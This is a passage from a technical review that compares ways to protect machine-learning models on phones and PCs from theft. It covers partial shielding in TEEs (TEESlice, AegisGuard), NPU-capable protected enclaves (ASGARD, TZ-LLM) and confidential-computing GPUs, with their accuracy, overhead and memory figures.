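The training loss includes the sum of the β values, which pushes the network towards linear attention. Afterwards, linear attention replaces the modules whose β is small.

The evidence on actual language models is thin, and the paper includes no tests of a model that generates text. Its section on large language models covers four vision transformers, tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. The adapters made up 0.089% of the computation, and accuracy fell by 0.235% in relative terms, but the 0.089% leaves out the non-linear steps and any ordinary attention that the TEE would have to run. The paper reports no attempts to steal these models. It does report attacks on BART, the text model from the original benchmark, where the copies were 55.49% accurate, compared with 56.05% under full shielding.

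*AegisGuard* shields only the more sensitive adapters. It reports that attackers' copies of the model were about 39% accurate, the same as under full shielding. It also reports that inference took a half to a third as long as with earlier partition methods and used a quarter of the TEE memory. But the adapters it exposes have learned from private data, so the owner is again choosing which parts to shield and relying on simulated attacks to check that choice.

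### What TEESlice asks of the owner

Wang and colleagues, whose own system keeps the whole model in the TEE, object that TEESlice requires changes to the model. An owner with a finished network has to train again and needs the original data. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the retraining took about as long as training the original network.

The owner also needs a public backbone that suits the task. All the published tests used ordinary photographs, faces or short texts, which resemble the data used to train public models. Models for medical scans or sensor readings might need more and larger slices to reach the same accuracy, or might never reach it.

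Memory is a problem for TEESlice on phones. Its prototype used 32 to 64 MB inside SGX, depending on the model and data set. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual allowance for TrustZone as 10 to 32 MB. Smaller batches or a leaner implementation might help, but nobody appears to have shown TEESlice working on a phone.

TEESlice does not help an owner who needs to protect the pretrained weights themselves. A company that trained its own language model from scratch has no public backbone to expose, and slices trained on top of the model would protect only the last and smallest part of the investment. The usual alternative is to disguise the exposed weights, but Zhou and colleagues broke three such schemes published in 2025 with a single attack, and they tested their own stronger disguise only against that attack.

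### Putting the accelerator inside the TEE

If the TEE could use the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), the main reason for splitting the model would disappear. Moon and colleagues built a system called ASGARD that allows this. It uses pKVM, the protected hypervisor in recent versions of Android, to run the whole model in a protected virtual machine with direct control of the NPU.

To extend the protection to the NPU, the hypervisor also sets up the IOMMU, the hardware unit that controls which memory the NPU can access. The virtual machine runs an ordinary operating system, so it can use the chip maker's NPU driver unchanged. This avoids a common obstacle in TrustZone, where the small secure operating system can't run that driver.

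The main source of overhead is interruptions. When the NPU reaches an operation it doesn't support, it signals the CPU. The untrusted operating system handles these signals, so each one forces a slow exit from the protected machine. ASGARD plans the computation so that unsupported operations run together. In the best result, for the object detector SSD-MobileNetV1, this cut the number of exits from 13 to 2, and inference took 1.36% less time than without protection. Moon and colleagues describe the overhead in general as near zero.

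Wang and colleagues put a whole language model inside TrustZone instead. Their system, TZ-LLM, leaves most of the NPU driver, about 60,000 lines of code, in the Normal world and adds to the TEE a driver of about 1,000 lines that only launches protected jobs. It also enlarges the secure memory when a request arrives and shrinks it afterwards. A naive version of this would delay the first word of Llama-3-8B's answer by 11.6 seconds. TZ-LLM avoids most of this delay by loading later layers while it computes earlier ones. After the first word, it generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly than an unprotected model.

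Neither system protects against someone who taps the memory chips, and the thief in this setting has physical access to them because they own the phone. Partial shielding on the same hardware has the same gap, because the shielded weights are stored in the same memory.

### Where partial shielding is no longer needed

An owner who chooses the hardware can already avoid choosing which layers to shield. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs support confidential computing, so a company that installs a private model on a customer's server can protect the whole model. Ordinary PCs don't have this option. *TEESlice* priced an H100, a Hopper card, at about $30,000 in June 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for a GeForce RTX 4090, which has no such protection.

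Phones and small boards can do without partial shielding if they have an NPU that a protected hypervisor or an updated secure operating system can isolate. The two prototypes show that this works on existing chips, but both used Rockchip boards. The device maker has to build in either design, because an app developer can't add it to a customer's phone. Partial shielding in TrustZone also depends on the device maker, since vendors control the software in the Secure world. It is therefore not clearly easier to deploy.

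Some small classifiers don't need the NPU. ResNet18 took 0.299 seconds inside the TEE on the HiKey 960 board with enlarged secure memory, which is fast enough for an app that classifies a photograph when the user taps a button but too slow for live video.

Partial shielding is still useful on older phones, on PCs with ordinary graphics cards, and on microcontrollers, whose secure memory is too small even for TEESlice's slices at their measured size. For PCs, TEESlice is the better-supported choice if the owner has a suitable public backbone and can retrain. On the other devices, the owner usually has to choose a few layers or tensors to shield and test that choice against simulated theft.
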